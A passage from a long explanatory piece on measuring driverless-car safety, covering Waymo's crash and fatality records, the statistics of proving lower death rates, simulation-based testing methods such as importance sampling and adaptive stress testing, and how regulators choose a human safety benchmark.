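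The remaining four were less clear. In one, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica during drop-off. Waymo says the car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour, faster than a person could have. But a school zone with a 15 mile per hour limit was 40 feet away, and a careful driver might already have slowed down. In another, a cyclist in Palo Alto entered a crosswalk against a red light and hit a Waymo that had stopped partway across it.

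Waymo wrote all of these reports and could have left out what its cars did to surprise the drivers behind them. Two of the cars hit from behind may have stopped for no good reason, one of them after detecting an emergency vehicle that possibly wasn't there. Still, the pattern matches the IIHS results and Waymo's own figures by crash type.

### Deaths

Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* counted three fatal crashes involving a Waymo by late August 2026.

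| When and where | What happened | The Waymo's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025, San Francisco | Seven-car crash | Empty and standing in traffic when a car hit it from behind |
| September 2025, Tempe, Arizona | A motorcyclist ran into the back of the Waymo, and another driver ran over the motorcyclist and fled | Empty and slowing to turn right |
| August 2026, Dallas | An SUV hit a man who had entered the road, and he fell into the opposite lane | Empty, and made contact with him after the SUV did |

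Humanoid Liability gives the month of the San Francisco crash. A Waymo spokesperson said that in Tempe, the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian, and the second vehicle arrived less than a second after the motorcycle hit (reprinted by Boing Boing, 2025). Platform Aeronaut's copy of the federal report, *NHTSA SGO crash report*, lists the Waymo's speed as 8 miles per hour.

The Dallas crash is the hardest to judge. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, police said the Waymo hit the man, while the company said he struck the car's left rear after it had slowed to about 5 miles per hour. The police investigation was still open at the time.

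#### How many deaths to expect

Two of these crashes happened within the period and places covered by Waymo's data. At a rounded rate of 1 death per 100 million miles, we would expect 2.7 deaths in 271.3 million miles. But Waymo counts vehicles in fatal crashes rather than deaths, so its figure of two isn't directly comparable with the 2.7.

Teoh and colleagues provide a better benchmark. They found 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles of non-freeway driving in Waymo's areas, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect about six vehicles in fatal crashes over Waymo's distance, compared with the two observed.

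If Waymo's true rate were equal to the human rate, it would have had about a 6% chance of two or fewer such crashes. The 95% interval for its rate runs from 96% below the human rate to 20% above it. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately.

Simple death rates are very unstable with so few events. In January, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reported a calculation by Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley. Waymo had two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, or one per 64 million, while Americans drive around 80 million miles for every death. This compares crashes with deaths, the unit problem described above. It also uses a national benchmark, which implies fewer than two fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage, while the local benchmark implies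 2.8. By June, the same two crashes amounted to one per 136 million miles. After the crash in Dallas, the figure was roughly one per 100 million.

#### How many miles would settle it

The distance needed depends on the cars' true rate of fatal crashes. For each possible rate, the table lists the total distance they must drive to have an 80% chance of proving that their rate is lower than that of human drivers.

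| Waymo's true rate | With the local benchmark (2.2 per 100 million miles) | With the round national rate (1 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% below the human rate | 215 million miles | 470 million |
| 80% below | 290 million | 630 million |
| 50% below | 880 million | 1.9 billion |
| 20% below | 6.4 billion | 14 billion |

(These figures come from an exact test, which needs somewhat more driving than the RAND formula used earlier.)

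Measured against the local benchmark, a fleet that is really half as deadly as human drivers would need about 610 million miles beyond the June total, or three years at 4 million miles a week. One that is 20% less deadly would need about 29 years. Zipper cites Koopman's estimate that a clear comparison would take around 2 billion miles, which is close to the table's figure for a fleet half as deadly as human drivers when the benchmark is the rounded national rate.

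With two fatal crashes, Waymo would have passed this test at about 290 million miles. With three, it would need about 350 million miles and could pass in November 2026 if there were no fourth. These distances assume that the local benchmark is right for the streets Waymo uses. If the correct figure were 1.5 per 100 million miles, Waymo would need about 520 million miles to pass with three fatal crashes.

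Koopman once calculated that Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to match human drivers, assuming 50,000 rides a week and a requirement of 300 million miles. That forecast is now out of date because the fleet has grown so much. By June 2026 the cars had covered most of the 300 million miles, but there had been at least one death.

### Whether fewer serious injuries mean fewer deaths

Serious crashes are down 95%, but deaths may not be down by as much. It would be reasonable to assume a similar drop if only luck separated fatal crashes from other serious ones. Among human drivers in Waymo's areas, about one in ten vehicles in serious crashes is in a fatal crash, based on Waymo's benchmark for serious crashes and the IIHS count of fatal ones.

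Waymo's ratio so far looks different. Its "serious injury or worse" category includes deaths, so the fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe should be two of its three serious crashes. The third may be a crash described in Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions*, in which a pedestrian suffered major injuries and nobody in the Waymo was hurt. As of mid-2024, it was the only crash that Waymo had classified as causing a serious injury.

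If fatal crashes had also fallen by 95%, we would expect 0.3 of them in 271.3 million miles, and the chance of two or more would be about 4%. The two that occurred are therefore weak evidence that deaths have fallen less than serious injuries. This could easily be a coincidence, particularly since the true reduction in serious crashes might be 85%. If fatal crashes had fallen by that much too, the chance of two or more would be over 20%.

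Deaths may plausibly fall less because of the kinds of crashes that remain. A cautious car avoids most crashes that it would cause itself and many that an alert driver could escape. The rest are crashes such as the one in San Francisco, where the Waymo was stopped in traffic and could do little about the car behind it. If a larger share of these involve extreme speed, they would be deadlier than the average serious crash. A comparison of all fatal crashes would count these deaths against parity, but they are not evidence that the car drives badly.

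The rate of deaths caused by the car's own mistakes is more uncertain. None of the three fatal crashes clearly resulted from how the Waymo was driving. Counting that as zero such deaths in 271.3 million miles, the rule of three gives a 95% confidence upper limit of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above the rounded overall death rate for human driving.

The serious-injury record does little to narrow the uncertainty about deaths, because a rare fault may kill people without first causing a series of lesser injuries. Suppose that once per 200 million miles, a car's software led it to stop in fast traffic and two people died. This fault alone would kill as many people per mile as human drivers do, yet the fleet would have about a one in four chance of covering 271.3 million miles without the fault appearing. If nothing touched the stopped car, Waymo's comparison would exclude the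 crash, as it excluded the US 101 crash.

Seat belts could also affect the two outcomes differently. Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, suggested to Zipper that passengers in robotaxis may be less likely to wear them. In the IIHS study, at least one person was unbelted in 5 of the 33 occupied Waymo cars that crashed. A passenger without a belt may be unhurt in a common low-speed collision but in great danger in a severe one.

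### Objections to the comparison

#### Slow streets and no freeways

Liu's main objection is that Waymo's cars have mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Excluding freeways from the human benchmark partly addresses this, and adjusting for location helps a little more. But the benchmark still averages over quiet streets and fast main roads when a neighbourhood has both.

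The IIHS data suggest that Waymo's cars drive more on slow roads than human drivers do. Of Waymo's police-reportable crashes, 48% were on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. None of Waymo's were on roads with a limit above 45, compared with at least 20% of human drivers'. Because speed makes crashes deadlier, the local benchmark of 2.2 fatal involvements per 100 million miles may well be too high for the roads Waymo uses.

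Waymo's comparison therefore provides no evidence about freeways, and that evidence may be slow to arrive. In November 2026, CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* reported that California had barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after a series of incidents, and that Waymo was suspending freeway driving everywhere.

#### Mild weather and late nights

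None of the five cities gets much snow, so the comparison doesn't test whether driverless cars match human drivers in a northern winter. This doesn't bias the comparison, since the human drivers in the benchmark had the same weather.

Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. This may make its cars look worse, since crash rates are higher late at night and the cars seem to do a lot of their driving then. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes.

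#### Empty cars

An empty robotaxi has no occupants to injure in a crash. Koopman estimated for Zipper that robotaxis should do only a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis, even if both had the same crashes. He assumed that a robotaxi is empty half the time and carries one person the other half, an average of 0.5 people, while an ordinary taxi always has a driver and carries one passenger half the time, an average of 1.5.

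The IIHS data allow a rough estimate of how empty cars affect the injury count. Of Waymo's 64 police-reportable crashes, 31 involved an empty car, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the 33 crashes involving an occupied car. If every car had been occupied and had the same injury risk as those 33, about 29 crashes would have involved possible injuries, instead of 21. The 81% reduction in injury crashes would then shrink to about 74%.

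Waymo replies that an airbag deploys whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is good evidence against the idea that empty cars explain most of the difference, but it is weaker for serious injuries, where there are too few cases to separate occupied cars from empty ones.

#### Old software and new cities

Waymo's total combines the miles driven by every software version since its driverless service began. Koopman argued in Zipper's article that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, because a bad one could suddenly make the cars dangerous. Waymo says that splitting the data would leave too little for statistical tests, and the newest miles make up most of the total.

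The published totals would probably have shown a large decline in ordinary safety. Waymo's injury-crash reduction was 82% in its data to December 2025, in the update to March (Waymo, 2026) and in the data to June. If the injury-crash rate had doubled between March and June, the cumulative reduction would have fallen to about 79%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) reported 0.6 injury crashes per million miles over the first 7.14 million miles, close to the current rate of 0.67.

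Serious crashes are too rare for this kind of check. An eight-week software release that covers 32 million miles would average about 21 injury crashes, so a doubling would stand out. It would average only 0.35 serious crashes. If an update made serious crashes five times as common, there would be about a one in six chance of having none before the next release.

Waymo leaves a city out of the comparison until it has enough miles there. Waymo (2025) left out Atlanta and Mountain View for this reason, and the June 2026 figures cover five areas but omit newer ones such as Miami and Dallas. The headline figures exclude a system's first months in a new city, when unfamiliar situations should be most common.

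#### Remote staff and extra driving

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that a safety record means little without details of how much remote staff help the cars. In a comparison with human drivers, this help is part of the system, so Waymo can fairly take credit for it. But the record then applies only to the present level of help, and would be weaker evidence of safety if Waymo gave each assistant many more cars to look after. Waymo cites an outside audit which concluded that its remote assistance follows industry standards.

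Even cars that are safer per mile could increase the total number of crashes if they led to much more driving. Waymo replies that it would have to raise total mileage by over 80% for this to happen, which it calls unrealistic. The margin is larger than Waymo claims for trips that replace human driving. At 18% of the human injury-crash rate, its cars would cause as many injury crashes as human drivers only if they drove about five and a half miles for every human mile they replaced. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a train journey, or that nobody would otherwise have made, adds risk however well the car drives.

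### Other operators

No federal rule requires American operators to publish how many miles their driverless cars travel. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that Waymo provides this figure voluntarily and other companies do not. The federal database includes the other companies' crashes, but no one can calculate their crash rates without the mileage.

Zoox, which runs robotaxis in Las Vegas, had 10 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, including those with a person supervising. The count alone doesn't show whether that record is good or bad. Cruise had 41 in driverless operation, nearly all in 2023, its last year of driverless service. The researchers judged that the Cruise car was or may have been the main contributor in 22% of these crashes, compared with 16% of Waymo's, but they could not compare how often the two companies' cars crashed.

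Tesla reported two injury crashes involving its robotaxis in July 2025 and none in the following months, according to Understanding AI. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, so Tesla would need only a little over 900,000 driverless miles without an injury crash to show a lower rate. But nobody outside the company can check whether it has done so, because its mileage is not public and almost all the important details in its crash reports are redacted.

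Baidu's driverless taxis in China fall outside the American reporting rules. Operators of driverless trucks on American roads have to report crashes, but a fair comparison would also need the trucks' mileage and a separate benchmark for human truck drivers on freeways. Waymo's results on city streets cannot be used to judge Baidu's taxis or driverless trucks. Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators require every operator to report mileage by month and location, and whether a person was supervising the vehicle.

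## Testing rare situations without waiting for them

Because it takes so long to learn much about deaths from a driving record, developers also create dangerous situations on purpose, usually in simulation. The results are hard to interpret because a car that crashes in 5% of simulated emergencies could be safer or more dangerous than a human driver, depending on how often such emergencies happen on real roads.

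### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in a simulation and then corrects for having done so. Suppose that another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and that a driverless car crashes in 1% of those cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is one per million trips. Engineers who simulated ordinary traffic would need about 100 million trips to see 100 crashes. With importance sampling, they would do this instead:

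1. Change the simulator so that a dangerous cut-in happens on half of all trips.
2. Simulate 20,000 trips. About 10,000 of them include a cut-in, and the car crashes on about 100.
3. Give each crash a weight, which is the natural probability of the events that led to it divided by their probability in the altered simulator. Here it is 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of trips. This gives 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one crash per million trips.

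The engineers get the right answer with one five-thousandth as many trips. When several random events lead up to a crash, the engineers multiply the ratios for each event to get the weight.

The estimate is accurate only if the weights are. If dangerous cut-ins actually happen on one trip in 2,000, the true crash rate is five per million, but the calculation still gives one per million. Simulating more trips would not correct this error, though it would make the estimate look more precise.

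The estimated crash rate will also be too low if the simulator leaves out a kind of event that causes crashes. Suppose the car also crashes whenever it meets a mattress on the road, which happens on one trip in 500,000. This raises the true rate from one crash per million trips to three, but a simulator without mattresses will never show the increase.

Adding mattresses at their natural frequency hardly helps. In about 98% of studies, none of the 10,000 trips without a cut-in will include a mattress, and the estimate will stay at about one per million. In the other 2%, a mattress will appear, and that single crash, with a weight of about 2, will raise the estimate to about 100 per million. The average over many studies would be correct, but almost every individual estimate would be too low by a factor of three.

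Engineers therefore need a good idea of what will make the car fail before they decide which events to make more common. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that this choice can be difficult. One remedy, the cross-entropy method, runs the simulation in several rounds and shifts each round towards the kinds of events that caused failures in the one before. It can still miss failures very different from those it has already found.

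### Dense reinforcement learning

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to control when the simulated traffic around the car under test became dangerous. At each moment, a separate calculation identified the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash and the manoeuvre most likely to cause it. The network then set the probability of that manoeuvre. All the other vehicles followed a model of ordinary driving based on recordings from Michigan. Since the researchers knew the natural probability of every manoeuvre, they could weight each crash to correct for the altered probabilities.

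To avoid the curse of rarity in training, the researchers discarded the moments when the other vehicles' actions did not affect the chance of a crash, and joined up the rest. In one experiment this removed 99.3% of the data. The network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while a network trained on all the data made no progress.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in about one in 300 tests, each 400 metres long, compared with one in 6 million in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed to within the precision of the experiment. Estimating the rate to within 30% took about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million, making it 2,100 times faster. For 25-kilometre trips, it was 940 times faster.

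The paper claims speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times. The highest figures come from two test tracks in Michigan, where a real car drove among virtual vehicles. The estimates needed only 156 and 117 tests, instead of more than 20 million. But the researchers had replaced their realistic traffic model with a simpler one, because the realistic model would still have required around 10,000 laps. A speed-up of 1,000 to 2,000 times is therefore a better guide to the method's performance in realistic traffic. If that speed-up also held for deaths, it would reduce the 8.8 billion miles in RAND's calculation to several million simulated miles.

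The tests also covered only part of the driving task. On the tracks, the car received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so the results do not show whether its own sensors would have detected real vehicles in the same positions. The simulations varied the other vehicles and the layout of the road, but not hazards such as bad weather or debris.

An early version of the method underestimated the crash rate because it trained the network on traffic that the network itself was controlling. If the network stops producing one kind of crash, its later training data contain no examples of that kind, and nothing corrects the omission. Feng and colleagues solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that triggered the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time. They could recognise the underestimate because they had also run 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic. A developer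 who adopted the method to avoid running so many tests would not have that check.

### The Autoware assessment

Liu and colleagues included this approach in a two-part safety assessment that outsiders can carry out without seeing a car's software. They tried it on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system that may be less capable than commercial ones.

The first part resembles a driving test and covers 14 competencies, such as following another car or turning left across traffic, with between 33 and 99 cases for each. The researchers graded each case's difficulty by comparing how hard the car would have to brake with how hard human drivers brake in similar situations. They ran every case three times, and a single collision meant the car failed that competency.

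Autoware passed 6 of the 14, according to Liu and colleagues. It handled traffic lights, vehicles cutting in and pedestrians on crosswalks without a collision. But it collided in 79% of the tests where a pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk, and in 71% of the tests where an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane.

The test concentrates on difficult cases and does not weight them by how often they occur, so these percentages are not crash rates. Nobody can test every possible distance and speed, so the method assumes that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. In the example of a vehicle cutting in, the calculation gives the car zero chance of failing an untested case close to one it has passed.

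The second part estimates a crash rate from about 3,500 laps that Autoware drove in a simulated version of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. The simulated human drivers sometimes overlooked a nearby vehicle, and the researchers adjusted how often this happened until the mix of crashes resembled the real one. These drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The researchers made dangerous manoeuvres more common and weighted the results to correct for this. They estimated that Autoware would crash 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times as often as human drivers.

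The true figure could be worse, because the researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of everything around it instead of having it use its sensors. The result is also a weaker test of importance sampling than it seems, because the researchers could have found the crash rate without it. A car that crashes every 330 miles would have about 100 crashes in 33,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic. Measuring the crash rate of a car that matches human drivers would be much harder.

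Another problem is that the simulator makes manoeuvres more common based on their estimated danger to a human driver. This should work well for a car with human weaknesses, but if the car has a weakness that human drivers don't share, the events that expose it may stay rare in the simulation, like the mattresses in the example above.

The laps revealed faults that nobody was looking for. In one small roundabout, Autoware got stuck if another vehicle entered at a particular position relative to it, a fault its developers have since fixed. Most vehicles entering the roundabout did not trigger the fault, which counts against assuming that a system that passes one case will pass similar ones. At a junction, Autoware stopped and blocked traffic to give way to a vehicle facing a red light, because its predictions did not account for traffic lights.

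The researchers also tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving software, version 12.5.5, on the track with a dummy car and a dummy child. It passed all ten cases, but ten passes are too few to show much. A car that failed a quarter of such cases would still pass all ten about 6% of the time.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system could fail, rather than estimating how often it fails. Researchers first used it on ACAS X, a system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Katz and colleagues put the rate of mid-air collisions involving airline jets at about one per 650 million flight hours, so accident records contain very few examples to learn from.

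In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) tested prototypes of ACAS X in simulated encounters. A search program influenced the chance events in each encounter, such as when a pilot turned or climbed. It received a large reward for a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft passed within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Otherwise, it lost points in proportion to the distance between them. It also lost points for every improbable event it used. By trying many variations, the program learned to find the most probable failures.

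The search can work without access to the internals of the system or most of the simulator. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a search that chooses only the seeds, the starting numbers for the simulator's random number generators, instead of setting each chance event directly.

The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilots took to respond, so a pilot who had received a sensible instruction to climb began climbing from below the other aircraft. In others, the pilot briefly moved against the instruction before obeying it. The researchers reported these cases to the developers while they were still changing ACAS X.

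The aircraft started in positions likely to bring them close together, and the search then looked for whatever else could go wrong, so the 18% is not an estimate of risk. The other 82 encounters don't prove safety either, because the search may have missed a possible failure.

To estimate overall rates, the developers used much larger sets of encounters without such a search. In one set of 75 million, ACAS X had 3.6 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, 17% fewer than the older system it was designed to replace. Simulation is more convincing here than for city streets because most encounters involve only two aircraft, and the engineers had nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States showing how aircraft behave. Engineers may have too little data for new types of aircraft, in which case, Katz and colleagues say, they have to rely on expert knowledge.

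A variant of the method runs an old and a new system side by side and looks for encounters in which only the new one fails. This could help a developer of driverless cars find what a software update has broken, but finding no such encounters would not prove that the update broke nothing.

Only mathematical proof can rule out a failure completely, and only under stated assumptions. Engineers have applied such proofs to neural networks that store a compressed version of ACAS X's instructions. They can check, for example, that a network always advises a climb when both aircraft are flying level and the other is below. Nobody could write a similar rule for every object a car might encounter on the road.

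### Replaying fatal crashes

Developers can also take dangerous situations from accident records. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They then simulated each crash with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers (*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain*, 2021).

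In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver who started the chain of events, and it avoided every crash. In the other 39, it replaced a driver responding to somebody else's mistake. It avoided 32 of those crashes and made four less severe. In the remaining three it made no difference, because another vehicle hit the car from behind.

The 52 are less surprising, since many fatal crashes begin with somebody speeding or running a red light. The 39 are a better test of skill, but they depend on the assumption that the other people involved would have moved as they did in the original crash, even though the Waymo might have been in a different place or braked earlier. They also depend on how accurately the researchers could work out speeds and positions from the evidence.

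Even a perfect reconstruction covers only crashes that human drivers had. It can help estimate how many deaths a machine would prevent, but not how many new ones it would cause. No record of human crashes from before 2018 would include a robotaxi stopped in a freeway lane, like the one on US 101.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so researchers have tried to estimate crash rates from them using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a few decades of river levels. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, applied it to vehicles crossing paths at traffic lights. They measured the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and the next one reaching it, with a gap of zero corresponding to a crash.

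The method looks only at gaps below some threshold, such as one second. The share of these near misses in which the gap is at least *y* seconds below the threshold is roughly

(1 + *ξy/σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

*σ* determines how quickly near misses become rarer as the gap shrinks, and *ξ* determines how the curve bends. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y/σ*). Setting *y* to the full one second gives the share of near misses that end in a crash.

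Suppose a car has a gap of less than a second once every 10,000 miles, and *σ* is 0.2 seconds. The table shows how much the predicted crash rate depends on *ξ*.

| *ξ* | Predicted miles per crash |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 580,000 |
| 0 | 1.5 million |
| −0.1 | 10 million |
| −0.2 | no crashes at all |

After a million miles, the engineers would have about 100 near misses, and the typical error in *ξ* would be about 0.1, so their predicted crash rate could easily be several times too high or too low. More driving would reduce this error, and a million miles is far less than the hundreds of millions needed to measure fatal crashes directly.

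A harder problem is the assumption that a crash is just a more extreme near miss. This is reasonable for a car that sometimes brakes a little late, but not for a learned component that occasionally fails to recognise something. A car that normally leaves pedestrians three seconds of room but fails to detect one in a million of them would have few near misses on record before it hit somebody.

### What a test catalogue misses

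A developer's catalogue of test situations cannot include kinds that nobody has thought of or encountered, but the developer can estimate how common such situations are.

The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the approximate chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. Suppose a fleet has encountered 20 strange objects on the road: eight mattresses, six ladders, three fridges, a sofa, a canoe and a kite. Three kinds have appeared once, so the chance that the next strange object will be of a new kind is about 3/20, or 15%.

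This method works because the next observation is in much the same position as one picked at random from the 20 and compared with the other 19. The picked observation has a 3 in 20 chance of being the sofa, the canoe or the kite, which each appear only once. The next observation therefore has about the same chance of being a new kind.

This would help engineers tell which kind of long tail they face. In the earlier comparison, two cars each met about 100 surprises in 100 million miles, one from a list of 100 kinds and the other from a list of 10,000. On the shorter list, about 37 kinds would appear exactly once, so the estimate is 37%. On the longer list, it is 99%. These match the shares of the hazard that remained in the earlier table, but engineers can estimate them without knowing how long the list is.

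The estimate depends on how they sort what they see. If they count the sofa as furniture along with the mattresses, the estimated chance of seeing something new falls to 10%, although the road is no safer. Like other evidence from past driving, the estimate may not carry over to a new city.

A developer might instead want to know how much driving it takes to see every kind at least once. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treated this as a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to get every coupon in a set. If there are *n* equally common kinds and *k* are still missing, the next observation is new with probability *k/n*, so the average wait is *n/k* observations. Adding up the waits gives

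*n*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)

If 100 kinds of surprise are equally likely, engineers need an average of 519 observations to see them all, and finding the last ten kinds takes more than half of those. To be 95% sure of having seen all 100, they need about 760. At one surprise per million miles, the average is 519 million miles. For 10,000 kinds, it is 98 billion miles.

Real situations are not equally common, which makes the wait longer. A kind that accounts for one surprise in 10,000 would take 10 billion miles to appear, on average, even if every other kind appeared quickly. Engineers therefore can't claim that a catalogue is complete without an assumption about how rare the rarest kind is. The Good–Turing estimate, which shows how common the missing situations are, is usually more useful because a system can match humans without handling every situation.

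### How well simulations predict real driving

All the simulation results above depend on how closely the simulator resembles real traffic. Much of the published evidence compares one simulation with another. For example, Feng and colleagues showed that their accelerated tests gave the same crash rate as their model of ordinary traffic. This checks the statistics but not whether the traffic model is realistic.

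The assessment of Autoware comes closer, since its simulated human drivers crashed about as often as real ones in Michigan. But the researchers had tuned the model to crash data, so some agreement was expected. People may also behave differently around a driverless car, so a simulator tuned to crashes between human drivers might not predict, for example, how often people hit a driverless car from behind. Liu and colleagues say that the gap between simulation and reality is one of the biggest challenges for their method, and they attribute it to unrealistic sensor data and unrealistic human behaviour.

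The Nvidia researchers' tests of rare obstacles offer some encouraging evidence that artificial images can predict the size of a real effect. Training on ordinary driving reduced accuracy by almost the same amount on artificial images as on real ones. But the tests used only 75 real images, and choosing the right action for a single image is much easier to simulate than several seconds of traffic.

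Realistic behaviour is harder to generate because there are few examples to learn from. In *Emergency Lane-Change Simulation*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched recordings of more than 110,000 vehicles on German motorways and found 520 emergency lane changes. They trained one neural network to generate more of them and a second to tell the generated ones from the real ones, so that the first had to produce more convincing ones. A physical model limited the movements to those a car can make. They developed this method partly because vehicles in earlier generated scenes may not behave like human drivers.

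A movement can be physically possible and still almost never happen. A crash in a generated scene reveals a possible fault, but engineers cannot use it to estimate the crash rate unless they know how often the scene would occur in real traffic, so they can weight it.

Simulating more miles does not correct these errors. Xiong and colleagues report that Waymo has driven over 32 billion kilometres (about 20 billion miles) in simulation. That is more than 70 times the driverless distance in its published safety data, yet its cars on public roads still had faults involving school buses and construction zones.

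A developer with a large fleet can check a simulator's predictions of common events. Before entering a new city, for example, the developer could predict how often its cars will brake hard or have minor collisions there, then compare the prediction with what happens over the next few months. But checking a predicted death rate this way would take as many miles of driving as the simulation was supposed to replace.

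## Which human to match, and what evidence regulators accept

A machine that has to match the average driver is allowed to kill as many people per mile as a population that includes drunk and distracted drivers. Requiring it to match a careful driver allows it far fewer failures of its own. Regulators have to choose between such standards and decide what evidence to accept before release, when nobody can yet measure the machine's death rate.

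### Four possible standards

After a four-year review of the law on self-driving vehicles, the law commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland suggested three possible safety standards. A machine could be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on British safety principles, everyone who responded to the commissions agreed that machines should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer.

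The average accident rate is the easiest standard to apply because it comes directly from accident statistics. A minority of very dangerous drivers raise this per-mile average, so most drivers are probably safer than average.

Waymo's model of a better driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), estimates when a sober person who is already looking at the danger would start to brake or steer. Nobody drives like this all the time. Waymo's researchers simulated the model responding to somebody else's mistake in some of the reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. It avoided 62.5% of them, and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The comparison is a demanding test of reactions, but it barely tests whether a car will recognise the danger.

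Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a third standard. It requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for roads to be safer than they would be without those vehicles. The Department for Transport regards this as a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who can drive well but don't always do so. The department found no agreed definition of a careful and competent driver, and no country counts the crashes and miles of careful drivers separately. The Dutch vehicle authority takes the standard to mean somebody good enough to start training as a driving examiner. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping includes a model of a driver who starts braking 0.75 seconds after judging that another vehicle is a risk.

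The fourth option is a multiple of human safety, such as Mobileye's original target of a thousand times.

The choice of which human to match matters more for rare situations than for ordinary driving. Suppose that average drivers cause 1 death per 100 million miles, a round figure, and that sober, attentive drivers cause half as many. If the machine causes 0.4 deaths over that distance in ordinary traffic, only the rest of the failure budget is left for rare situations. The last column applies this remainder to the earlier example of 100 kinds of rare situation, each arising once per million miles, in which one failure in ten is fatal.

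| Standard | Deaths allowed per 100 million miles | Left for rare situations | Failures allowed in each rare situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 1 | 0.6 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Sober, attentive driver | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Five times as safe as the average | 0.2 | Nothing | Not achievable |

Halving the benchmark cuts the number of crashes allowed in rare situations to a sixth of what it was. Under the strictest standard, the machine would fail even if it handled every rare situation perfectly, because its ordinary crashes alone exceed the limit.

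### How much safer people want machines to be

Surveys suggest that many people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human-driven ones. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Yang and Xu asked one group of people in China what level of risk they would accept from self-driving cars, and another group what they would accept from human-driven cars. From the difference, the researchers estimated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars before people would tolerate them.

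Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) attribute part of this demand to people's belief that they drive better than average, which makes a car only slightly better than average look like a step down. Many people overrate their driving, but the reasoning is sound for those who really are better than average. By the figures above, a sober, attentive driver who switched to a car that only matched the average would double the rate at which their trips kill people.

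British evidence is less clear. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the government's proposed "competent and careful" standard and 39% opposed it. The Department for Transport later commissioned six public workshops, where support for the standard was moderate and rose when participants understood that it was higher than average. Participants tended to describe good driving as a set of habits rather than a crash rate. A DG Cities survey found that safety was not a priority for many respondents, but that a standard above "competent and careful" could significantly increase support.

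These survey results don't give regulators a number to adopt. Most respondents had never ridden in a driverless car, and their answers could change with experience or after one widely reported crash.

### Whether to release a machine that is only slightly better

Requiring a large safety margin also leads to more deaths if it keeps a safer-than-human machine off the road. In RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared releasing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They simulated many combinations of assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. Early release saved more lives in nearly all cases in the short term and in every case in the long term. In some cases, the difference was hundreds of thousands of American lives.

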